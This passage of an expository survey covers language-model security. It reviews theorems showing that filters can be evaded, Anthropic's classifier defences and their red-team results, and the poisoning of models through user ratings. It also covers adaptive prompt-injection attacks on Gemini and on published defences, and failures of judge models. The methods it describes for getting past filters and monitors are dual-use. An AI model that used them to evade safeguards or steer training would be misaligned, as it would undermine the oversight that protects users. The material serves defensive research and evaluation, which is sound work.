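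In general, let β be the least amount by which each sentence written by P₋ raises the logarithm of those odds, on average. Sentences score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and P₋ averages at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. Then there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

Common precautions only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the operator starts every conversation with an instruction to behave well, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the operator generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences. In the example, generating 100 replies adds one sentence.

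The theorem requires the model to have some fixed chance of turning bad and staying that way, however long the text, because P₋ must stay ill-behaved after any prompt. A non-zero chance of bad behaviour is not enough. If the model had a 10% chance at every sentence of correcting itself for good, long runs of bad text would become vanishingly rare, no fixed α would fit, and the theorem would not apply. The model's parameters must also stay the same while it is in use.

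Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using a copy they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Prompts sampled from that copy changed the original model's behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as predicted. But they tested for disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, which a single sentence can express. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas instructions for a dangerous procedure need many accurate sentences.

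The theorem also does not account for filters. The prompts in its proof consist of text typical of the ill-behaved component, and a separate classifier might well recognise them.

### Harmful prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, classifiers of the input cannot be enough. Take any language model and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. Under a cryptographic assumption, there exist a modified model and a second source of prompts with these properties:

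- Prompts from the second source make the modified model reply as the original would to a plainly harmful request.
- The modified model behaves exactly like the original on nearly all harmless prompts.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

A source of harmful prompts and a source of harmless ones are *computationally indistinguishable* to a filter if they differ, but finding the difference takes more computation than the filter can do. Suppose that no filter with this limit can block one source more than 0.1 percentage points more often than the other. A filter that blocks 1% of the harmless prompts then blocks at most 1.1% of the harmful ones. To block 90% of the harmful prompts, it would have to block at least 89.9% of the harmless ones.

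The result depends on the gap in computing power because a model can act on information in a prompt that a weaker filter can't extract. It also relies on the unproved cryptographic assumption that *time-lock puzzles* are secure. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. Quantum computers could break the particular puzzles used in the proof, and Ball and colleagues leave open whether other kinds would work.

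The formal theorem applies only when the filter uses far less computation than the model. If the model takes about t steps per token, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. It doesn't cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation.

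Two further theorems cover every filter that runs in a practical amount of time, including filters stronger than the model. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by holding the private key that matches a public one. The theorems could therefore apply to a sabotaged model, but not to an ordinary user looking for a jailbreak.

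Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them have a similar limit. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive certain kinds of edits, then for some models a harmful prompt can survive a filter that makes only those edits.

Output filters have an easier task because they see both the prompt and the reply. They are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text, so Ball and colleagues consider replies whose harm shows only in their consequences, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They prove that for every sufficiently varied model, there is a second model whose replies are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can tell these replies from the first model's, even if the filter does more computation than the model.

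Ball and colleagues call this a natural setting, and it is easy to imagine replies whose harm is hard to foresee. But the proof constructs the standard of harm together with the model, so it doesn't establish that any particular real-world harm is this hard to detect. Weapons instructions in plain language, for example, are much easier for a filter to detect.

### From some models to a deployed one

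The theorems prove that models exist for which filtering fails. They do not show that a particular company's model responds to the disguised prompts, or that a particular filter misses them. The proofs use models altered to respond to these prompts, and Ball and colleagues accept that such models may seem contrived.

They answer that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a weakness that had seemed theoretical let an attacker steal over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This precedent is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how many deployed filters have the weakness. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) puts the computing gap to practical use against commercial filters.

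An operator could close the gap by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the operator might then as well use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to ensure the filter was safe. The objection is weaker when the operator trusts the model and worries only about users manipulating it. A second copy of the model that only judges requests might then be worth having, although it could roughly double the cost.

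Another option is to give the filter access to the model's internal activations. The theorems apply to filters that can query the model during training but cannot see inside it when judging a prompt. A filter with access can use the results of computation that it lacks the resources to do itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model, but they don't prove that access to the internals is enough.

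Operators can also limit or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger a filter. This works against users who have to search for a jailbreak, because their failed attempts trigger the filter. It does little against someone who already has an undetectable prompt, unless the replies are recognisably harmful.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are trained on examples generated from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies of both kinds. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and inserting them into known jailbreaks. If a new threat appears, they can amend the list and generate new training data.

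The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful and can stop it partway through, so the system doesn't have to hold back the reply until the classifier has read all of it.

To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A *universal jailbreak* had to produce answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

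None of the 113 reports achieved this, though nine got answers to more than six questions. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers. One report seemed to succeed only because a software error kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

The result came from a version that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it can't be combined with the much lower refusal rate and computing overhead of a later version. The later version cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it used 23.7% more computation. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the inconvenience to chemists.

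Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, also reports a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. By the end of the week, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on the test, and four of them had got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because they could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the test.

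### Reading both sides of the exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general ways to defeat the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request.

Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. This difference suggests that other attacks could lower the score less.

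The first remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. This improved robustness but needed 50% more computation than the earlier classifiers. The next version screened every exchange with a classifier that needed little computation and passed only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier could then raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

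The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the model has already produced. On an open 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe's errors also differ somewhat from the external classifier's, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

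A harmful exchange can begin with the same words as an innocent one. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe isn't penalised for treating the shared opening as harmless. Averaging scores over 16 tokens also keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

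| System | Added computation (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large, and Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the rate testers found vulnerabilities in the earlier design, they would be expected to find 3.7 in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

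Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody found one for the two-stage system in its main test either, but experts outside the reward programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The theorem about input filters doesn't apply to the probe, because the probe reads the model's activations, but this doesn't prove that the probe is safe. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges collected beforehand, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

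Tests for universal jailbreaks don't cover narrower failures, which have to be judged separately. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that the government had given evidence only of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to fix flaws in a piece of software. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the government's report, argued that this was ordinary defensive work and that a model unable to do it would be worse at fixing bugs.

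## Systems that learn from the users who try to mislead them

Many systems learn from what their users do, which gives users another way to manipulate them. A user who supplies misleading data can change how such a system makes its later decisions, whereas a loan applicant who fakes a figure to get past a filter or a fixed rule affects one decision.

### Faking a best response

A defender who moves first needs to know what the opponent wants. One way to find out is to try several strategies and infer the opponent's payoffs from how they respond to each. This fails if the opponent responds as if they had different payoffs, as Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*.

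In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The defender decides how often to guard each one, and the attacker learns these frequencies before choosing a target. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A successful attack on A is worth 3 to the attacker, and one on B is worth 1. A defender who knows this guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Either attack then gives the attacker ¾ on average. The standard solution assumes that the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so the defender's average payoff is −¼.

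Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the attacker values both targets equally, so the defender guards each half the time. The attacker attacks A and gets 1.5 on average, twice as much as before, while the defender's payoff falls to −½. The defender cannot detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could behave the same way.

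Guarding each target half the time is also the defender's *maximin* strategy, the one that maximises the defender's worst-case payoff. The defender could have calculated it without observing the attacker. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to the maximin strategy, in which case the defender gains nothing from trying to learn.

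*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to Stackelberg games in general. In one example, which works like a negotiation, the leader offers the follower a share of one unit, and the follower can accept or take an outside option worth 0.1. A leader who knows the option's value offers 0.1 and keeps 0.9. But if the follower always acts as if the option were worth 0.9, the leader learns to offer 0.9 and keep 0.1.

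A follower can provably bring about almost any outcome that gives the leader at least the maximin payoff, but none that gives the leader less. The follower does this by appearing ready to respond in the most damaging way to every strategy except the one they want the leader to choose. A follower who knows the leader's payoffs can calculate the best lie quickly, whichever learning method the leader uses.

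### Committing to how reports will be used

The lie about target A works because the defender always plays the best strategy against the payoffs they have learned. Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy, which assigns a strategy to each set of payoffs they might learn.

For example, if the attacker seems to value A and B equally, the defender could commit to guarding A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really values them equally will attack B, and the defender gets −0.51, almost the same as before. An attacker who is pretending must also attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets only 0.51. They would have earned 0.75 by behaving honestly, provided that the defender still guards A 75% of the time and B 25% after learning the true payoffs.

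The defender has to choose the response to each report carefully. If the defender always guarded B one percentage point less, an honest attacker who preferred A would find A guarded 75% of the time and B 24%. That attacker would switch to B, and the defender's payoff would fall to −0.76.

Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy in security games with a finite list of possible attackers. The best policy maximises the worst-case ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would have been if the attacker had been honest. Under this policy, no attacker on the list gains by lying. In Stackelberg games generally, finding the best policy is NP-hard.

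In tests on randomly generated games, the policy was usually only slightly better than ignoring manipulation. It made a large difference when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other attacker then had someone useful to imitate. The model also assumes that the attacker never stops pretending. In the example, an attacker who needed to succeed only once could pretend until the defender settled on a strategy and then attack A, which has a guard only half the time.

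### Recommender platforms

Users of a recommender platform may also disguise their preferences, but usually to get better recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game. The platform commits to a way of choosing recommendations and updates its estimate of the user's preferences after each response. A naive user does whatever is best at the moment, such as clicking on every appealing film. A strategic user considers how each click will affect future recommendations and chooses the behaviour with the best long-run result.

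Suppose a user likes four-fifths of a platform's horror films and one-fifth of its comedies, but the platform sorts users into only three groups, horror fans, comedy fans and people who click on anything. If the user naively clicks on every film they like, the platform puts them in the last group and recommends equal numbers of horror films and comedies, so they like half of what they see. A strategic user ignores even the comedies they like, gets a feed that is 99% horror, and likes about 80% of it.

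The platform also benefits in this example, because it earns money from clicks. Cen and colleagues show that strategic behaviour helps the platform when its interests and the user's are similar enough. The user is then correcting for the platform's crude categories.

The same behaviour can mislead a platform that wants to change its algorithm. In its data, this user never clicks on comedies. If the platform considers showing fewer horror films, perhaps because some are toxic, it will expect to lose clicks. But the user may respond by clicking on the comedies they used to ignore. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict a loss from a change that would bring a gain. They also prove, more generally, that the prediction can be badly wrong even when the new algorithm is very similar to the old one and the platform can model almost any pattern of behaviour.

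Adding more user types to the platform's model can also backfire. A new type may fit the user's pretence better but lead to recommendations the user doesn't want, so the user has to behave even less naturally to avoid being classified as that type. Cen and colleagues show that naive users cause neither problem.

A platform could switch to signals that users are less likely to manipulate, such as how long they look at a post, but users may adapt again once they find out. Cen and colleagues recommend removing users' reason to pretend. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing from strategic behaviour and naive users receive at least a specified benefit. A platform could move towards this by offering a choice of algorithms or letting users give feedback on the one it uses.

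Experimental evidence suggests that people adapt in this way. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Each participant also read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it mainly used listening time.

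Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that makes it hard to explain why their behaviour also depended on whether they expected recommendations for themselves. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behaved strategically on real platforms, for example by ignoring things they liked, browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods. Participants were told how the algorithm learned, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately users work this out for themselves.

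### Feedback that rewards honesty

A recommender can give each user a different feed, but raters who help train a language model usually influence one model that everybody shares. A method of combining their reports is *strategyproof* if each rater does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

Suppose five raters say how many sentences a chatbot's answers should have, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. Their honest reports are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3.4. If the last rater says 50, the mean rises to 12.4, which is too high for them, but if they say 13, it is exactly 5. The median, or middle report, is 3 in every case. A rater who wants more than the median can only lower it or leave it unchanged by lying, so they have no reason to lie.

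RLHF usually combines raters' choices between answers rather than numerical ratings. In the standard method, a *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, these scores rank answers by *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly chosen alternatives.

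Raters can manipulate a Borda count without exaggerating how strongly they feel. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. A wins 80% of its comparisons with the other two answers, and B wins 70%. If the two raters who favour B falsely say that they prefer C to A, A's share falls to 60% and B comes first.

This seems to conflict with the finding in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that raters can no longer manipulate the model when only the direction of each preference counts. But that analysis assumes the model chooses between each pair of answers separately, in proportion to the votes. Falsely voting for C over A then only makes the model choose C over A more often, which the two raters don't want. The lie helps them when training instead pushes the model towards the answer with the highest overall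 score.

### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof adapts a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

Suppose the rule follows one of ten raters. That rater gets a benefit of 1 from answer X and 0.99 from answer Y, while the other nine get 0 from X and 1 from Y. The rule picks X, for an average benefit of 0.1, although Y would have given 0.999. A rule that can choose only between two fixed answers also does badly if both are useless to everyone.

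They avoid this limit by allowing raters a small gain from lying and by adding assumptions. Their method describes each rater's preferences as weights on d features of an answer, such as length or politeness. It estimates each rater's weights from n comparisons, along with a margin of error, and takes the median weight across raters for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

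A rater's gain from lying is then at most proportional to √(d/n), so it shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in average benefit compared with the best possible model is at most

√(d/k) + κk√(d/n),

where κ is larger when the comparisons tell the developer less about the best model. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the developer needs eight times as many comparisons in total.

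The guarantee requires that a rater's benefit be a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. This independence may be hard to achieve in practice. For example, it may be hard to make answers more thorough without making them longer. Each rater's comparisons must also be informative about every model that training might produce, because a lie could lead to any of them. The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean. If a tenth of raters care intensely about a feature and the rest don't care at all, its median weight is zero no matter how many raters there are.

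Another strategyproof method is to pick a rater at random for each question and follow that person's choice. A false answer matters only when the method picks the person who gave it, and then it makes the result worse for them. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that one model can reproduce this procedure on average, at least approximately. The procedure can do arbitrarily badly when a few people care strongly about something and the majority weakly prefer the opposite. But it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit on four sets of real preferences, one of them from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers. Nobody in these tests was trying to manipulate the result.

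Some researchers instead give raters an incentive to be honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a system in which honest workers gain more influence or payment over time, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that developers cannot rely on contracts or test questions when raters are anonymous users. It proposes filtering and weighting users' ratings with a quality signal based on performance gaps between models. A user who rates dishonestly on only one subject might still pass such a filter.

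Anonymous users can also open several accounts, and strategyproofness does not protect against that. In the example with five raters, the last rater cannot raise the median with one report. If they used five accounts to report 50 each time, they would supply five of the nine reports and the median would be 50.

### Steering a model through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a language model for everyone by rating its answers. The user can choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but cannot write the reply or edit the training data directly. To attack the model, the user prompts it so that it sometimes gives a false or harmful answer, and rates that answer positively. The researchers trained small open models on a mixture of these ratings and ordinary feedback.

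In one test, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, who wanted the model to treat an invented animal as real. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before training. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

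Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, the original model chose the false statement 34% of the time. After training on 100 of the attacker's examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push in one direction, while most other feedback is about unrelated things and does not counteract them. Median-based methods have the same problem, because a median protects against one dishonest rater only if several others have rated the same thing, and on an obscure subject the attacker may be the only rater.

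The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them from the attacker, the model still answered questions about the invented animal and the financial news based on its original training. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to teach. When only 200 of 2,000 examples came from the attacker, the model used the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions, probably because it had already learned that pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely.

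The training method mattered too. Most of the tests used one that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. With a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. This looks much weaker, although they regard it as comparable.

The systems most exposed to such attacks are chatbots whose developers retrain them on ratings from the public without careful screening. Hillel and colleagues write that providers often use such ratings alongside those of paid raters, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports growing interest in training on them directly. Coding assistants that learn from users' ratings deserve particular attention because of the result for insecure code. Models that are never trained on users' ratings are not exposed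 in this way. The risk is lower if the developer chooses the questions and knows who the raters are, because one person then controls much less of the data.

Other developers can face the same problem if they train on public collections of ratings. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people type any question, read answers from two models and vote for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which makes it harder to favour a particular company. But users still choose both the question and the winner, so a developer who trained on these votes would need to screen them. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that commercial providers apply to their own feedback, so it is unknown how many deployed chatbots one user could steer.

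## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts to it

A real attacker chooses a method after the defender has committed to a defence. The easiest test, which is to run a collection of published attacks against the defence and count how many succeed, reverses this order, because the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the defence. Preferring filter A in the two-filter example because it did well on last year's traffic is the same mistake.

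Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against both fixed and adaptive attacks, using prompt injections designed to make an assistant leak a user's private data. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then used their attack methods to generate new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The best of these succeeded 53.6% of the time by email and 94.6% of the time in a calendar invitation.

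*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the same problem in earlier research on image classifiers. Some defences looked strong only because they made the standard gradient-based search for attacks fail. Attacks adjusted for this got past seven of the nine defences that a major conference had accepted that year.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, made the same case for language models. For each of their 12 defences, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work from four families:

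- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model on the score of each attempt.
- Search keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model write variations on them.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defences are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples. On harmful requests from HarmBench, an attack using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. A gradient-based attack on RPO succeeded 96% of the time.

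The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injection. The table gives results for seven of them, used to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI assistants that use tools such as email. The ready-made attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. The search could make up to 800 queries, and the median covers only the cases where it succeeded.

| Defence | Ready-made attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to success | Ordinary tasks completed |
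|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The ready-made attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard, but the search usually did. The ready-made attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A tester who used only the ready-made attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no protection.

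Two of the remaining three defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model to ignore injected instructions. Attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested and against MetaSecAlign in 96%. The third, Data Sentinel, is a detector that its developers trained with a minimax objective to prepare it for adaptive attackers. Attacks found by reinforcement learning still got past it every time. Minimax training protects only against the kinds of attack included in the training search, and these attacks were presumably of another kind.

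These success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different attacks on different defences and mostly followed the test procedure in each defence's original paper. They also gave the attackers a lot of computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. When attacking the filters, the search could see the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user could not.

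The study left out defences that make the assistant plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the study's scenarios. These defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but the study did not test them, so it does not show that every kind of defence fails.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

A defence that can be broken may still be worth having if it makes attacks more expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on what they spend, so a defence could protect a system by raising the cost of an attack as well as by lowering its success rate. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers, but they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

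The strength of this argument depends on how much effort a defence adds to an attack. In the table, spotlighting raises the median number of queries from 13 to 14, too small an increase to deter an attacker. PIGuard raises it to 46 and stops the search in 29% of cases, but with it the assistant completes little more than half as many ordinary tasks as before.

The human competition gives mixed evidence. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so an attacker would need nearly 30 times as many attempts. With a version of GPT-5 in the same scenario, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%).

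Shi and colleagues estimate that developing a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10. Even a defence that made this ten times as expensive would leave it under $100. The attacker also has to pay only once, because the same text worked in most of the test conversations, which the attacker had not seen before.

Combining defences can make a larger difference. Shi and colleagues followed the untrusted text with a warning to the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, their strongest attack method succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 without the warning and 6.2% with it. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their information with somebody they trust.

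### A test procedure

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing a defence.

1. State what the attacker can see and spend. The attacker may have access to the model's parameters, to its probabilities or only to its replies, and the budget may be in queries, computation or working hours. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly how the defence works.
2. Design the attack for this defence. The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on a Llama model when it knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when it had a full description. AI agents can now design adaptive attacks themselves, and *Claudini* (2026) argues that testing with them should be the minimum standard for any defence.
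3. Run older attacks as well. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences with three attack methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than attacks developed against the undefended one. They suspect that the defences gave the search poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness.
4. Increase the effort until success levels off, then try another method. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but people succeeded in scenarios where it had failed. A plateau can therefore reflect the limits of the attack.
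5. Add human testers. In 29 scenarios that both had attempted, the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This comparison favours people, since many participants worked on each scenario and the search ran once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the other two who did so were less successful than the search.
6. Check the successes by hand.
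7. Measure how many harmless requests the defended system refuses, and how well it does ordinary tasks.
8. Report the success rate at each level of effort.

The attackers used to test the co-trained language models revised their requests after each reply, but they were not designed to attack those models specifically, so the tests meet only part of the second requirement.

### Checking successes by hand

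Most studies use a judge model to decide whether an attack has succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that one such judge had classed as harmful, from four open models under five kinds of attack. The labellers considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful, although they counted any reply that tried to help with the harmful request, even if its information was wrong.

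The researchers then gave four other judge models a sample in which half the replies were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The sample left out every reply the first judge had considered safe, including the many plain refusals that are easy to classify, so the result does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. It also doesn't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, so a tester should check some of the attacks reported as failures as well.

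Judge errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts. One of the attacks in the study could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

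Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. It helps to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. They had reason to, because one of their attacking models had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence about the defence.

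### Success against effort

A success rate alone doesn't show how much effort an attack took. *Fair ASR* compared 11 attacks under the same limit on calls to the target model and found that their ranking changed when the limit changed. Handwritten templates and simple repeated sampling remained competitive with newer methods. Attacks that use a second language model involve a trade-off between calls to the target and calls to that second model, so a tester should report both.

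Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot success against computation. For each limit on the number of attempts, they calculate two numbers:

- the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that limit
- the average computation spent per request, counting the target model, the judge and any attacking model, and stopping at the first success.

Plotting an attack's success rate against the computation it uses gives a curve, which in these tests ran from one attempt to ten. The point where the curve reaches 50% shows how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half the requests. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this was 23 trillion operations for stock templates, 39 trillion for an attack that rewrites the request, and 400 trillion for a gradient-based search. The success rates after ten attempts, 94% for the templates and 73% for the search, show little of this difference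 in computation.

Which of two models is harder to break can also depend on how much computation the attacker uses. When the attack rewrote requests, an original Qwen3 model was harder to break than its safety-trained version at low levels of computation but easier at high ones, so a test at a single level could have favoured either model. Averages across topics can mislead as well. Against the safety-trained model, succeeding on half of the requests about harassment took about five times as much computation as succeeding on half of those about computer crime.

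Measuring only computation leaves out human effort and the risk of losing an account. The attacks also needed little computation. Running the gradient-based search on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single processor, or about one to three minutes per request, so even a large relative increase might not deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used only three general attacks, none designed for a particular defence, and relied on a small judge model to count the successes.

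### A layered defence under ten attempts

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested jailbreak defences that need no training. A self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting marks the message as data that the model should not take instructions from. Their layered defence uses both. The model then rereads its reply without the rest of the conversation, and the system replaces the reply with a refusal if the model considers it harmful.

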